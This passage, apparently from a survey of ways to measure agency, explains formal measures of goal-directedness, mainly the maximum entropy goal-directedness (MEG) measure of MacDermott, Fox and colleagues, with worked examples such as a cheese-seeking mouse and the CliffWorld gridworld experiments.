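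Calculating a score requires specifying the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. For a person, it also requires deciding where the agent ends. Kosoy asks whether a human's inputs and outputs are light on the retina and muscle movements, or electrical signals at the edge of the brain or the cortex. These requirements and the incomputability of K put the measure far from any experiment, but it comes closer than the other proposals here to measuring intelligence without assigning a goal. Unlike Legg and Hutter's Υ, it doesn't require ability across a wide range of environments, so a chess specialist could score very high on a goal that involves only chess.

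### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a measure that a computer can calculate, at least in small worlds. They also begin with Dennett, and count a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps to predict its actions.

To make predictions, they need to know how a system with a given goal would behave if it were only partly successful. They take each level of expected utility that a policy could reach and find the policy that reaches it with as much randomness as possible. This policy assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. When there is only one choice to make, it gives each action a probability proportional to

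e^(β × expected utility of the action),

where β measures competence. With β at 0 the choice is random, and with a very large β it is almost always the best one. MEG uses the β that predicts the real behaviour best, and measures how much better that prediction is than a random guess.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction has a β of about 0.69 and also gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is

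0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50,

compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the highest value for a single choice between two actions, and one that moves at random gets 0.

Rescaling the utility function, adding a constant to it or reversing its sign leaves MEG the same. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that scores like the first mouse's could be made negative. The signed and unsigned versions resemble Υ and |Υ| on a symmetric machine. MEG is 0 for any goal that the system can't influence.

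When the utility function is unknown, the measure is the highest MEG across a chosen class of utility functions. If the class contained every function of the system's own actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, which is the triviality problem again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing utility functions that depend on other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They note that one could instead penalise complex utility functions, as the credit-and-charge measures do.

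In the light example, with utility functions that depend only on the light, the light-seeker gets 0.69 per choice. The coin-tosser and the agent that always goes left both get 0, because knowing where the light is doesn't help to predict what either of them does. But if the tester measures only reward, the light-seeker's score falls to 0, and if the tester measures the direction of movement, the agent that always goes left gets 0.69. The result depends on the tester thinking of the right variable, so MacDermott and colleagues don't treat a low MEG as evidence that an agent has no goal.

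MacDermott and colleagues ran two experiments in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind pushes it one square upwards 30% of the time. It gets 10 points on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They measured maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) both with these points as the known utility and with an unknown utility represented by a small neural network.

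One experiment tested variants of a good policy that took random actions between 10% and 90% of the time. Both versions of MEG fell as the policy became more random, as a measure of goal-directedness should. But Υ would also rank these policies in that order, because they were pursuing the environment's reward.

In the other, more informative experiment, MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal from one square to two, three and four, and used the best policy for each. When the utility function was known, MEG fell as the task got easier, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that the agent was aiming at it. When the utility function was unknown, MEG stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of reaching only those squares explained its path better than its real goal did. MEG correctly indicated that the agent was pursuing something,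 but the best-fitting utility function was not the one that produced the behaviour.

In the same paper, MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that shows another way MEG can suggest the wrong goal. If the light-seeker affects the light only through a switch, its MEG will be at least as high for the switch's position as for the light. This helps an observer detect a long-term goal from short-term steps, but the observer can't tell from MEG whether the agent's goal concerns the light or the switch.

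MEG doesn't measure intelligence either. A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese by simple reflex gets the maximum score for that choice, and so would a mouse that reasoned its way to the same move. The maximum grows with the number of choices and available actions, so a high total may only reflect a longer task. The score also covers only the situations in which the observer watched the system. Two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of the world and get very different scores.

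Calculating MEG requires running various policies in the environment, which may take too much computing in large environments. When a neural network represents the utility function, the algorithm may also miss the best-fitting goal, so its result is only a lower limit on MEG. MacDermott and colleagues add that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would reveal little, because the text is the model's action. They hope to define utility functions over a neural network's internal states instead, so that the evidence about its goal would not come from behaviour alone.
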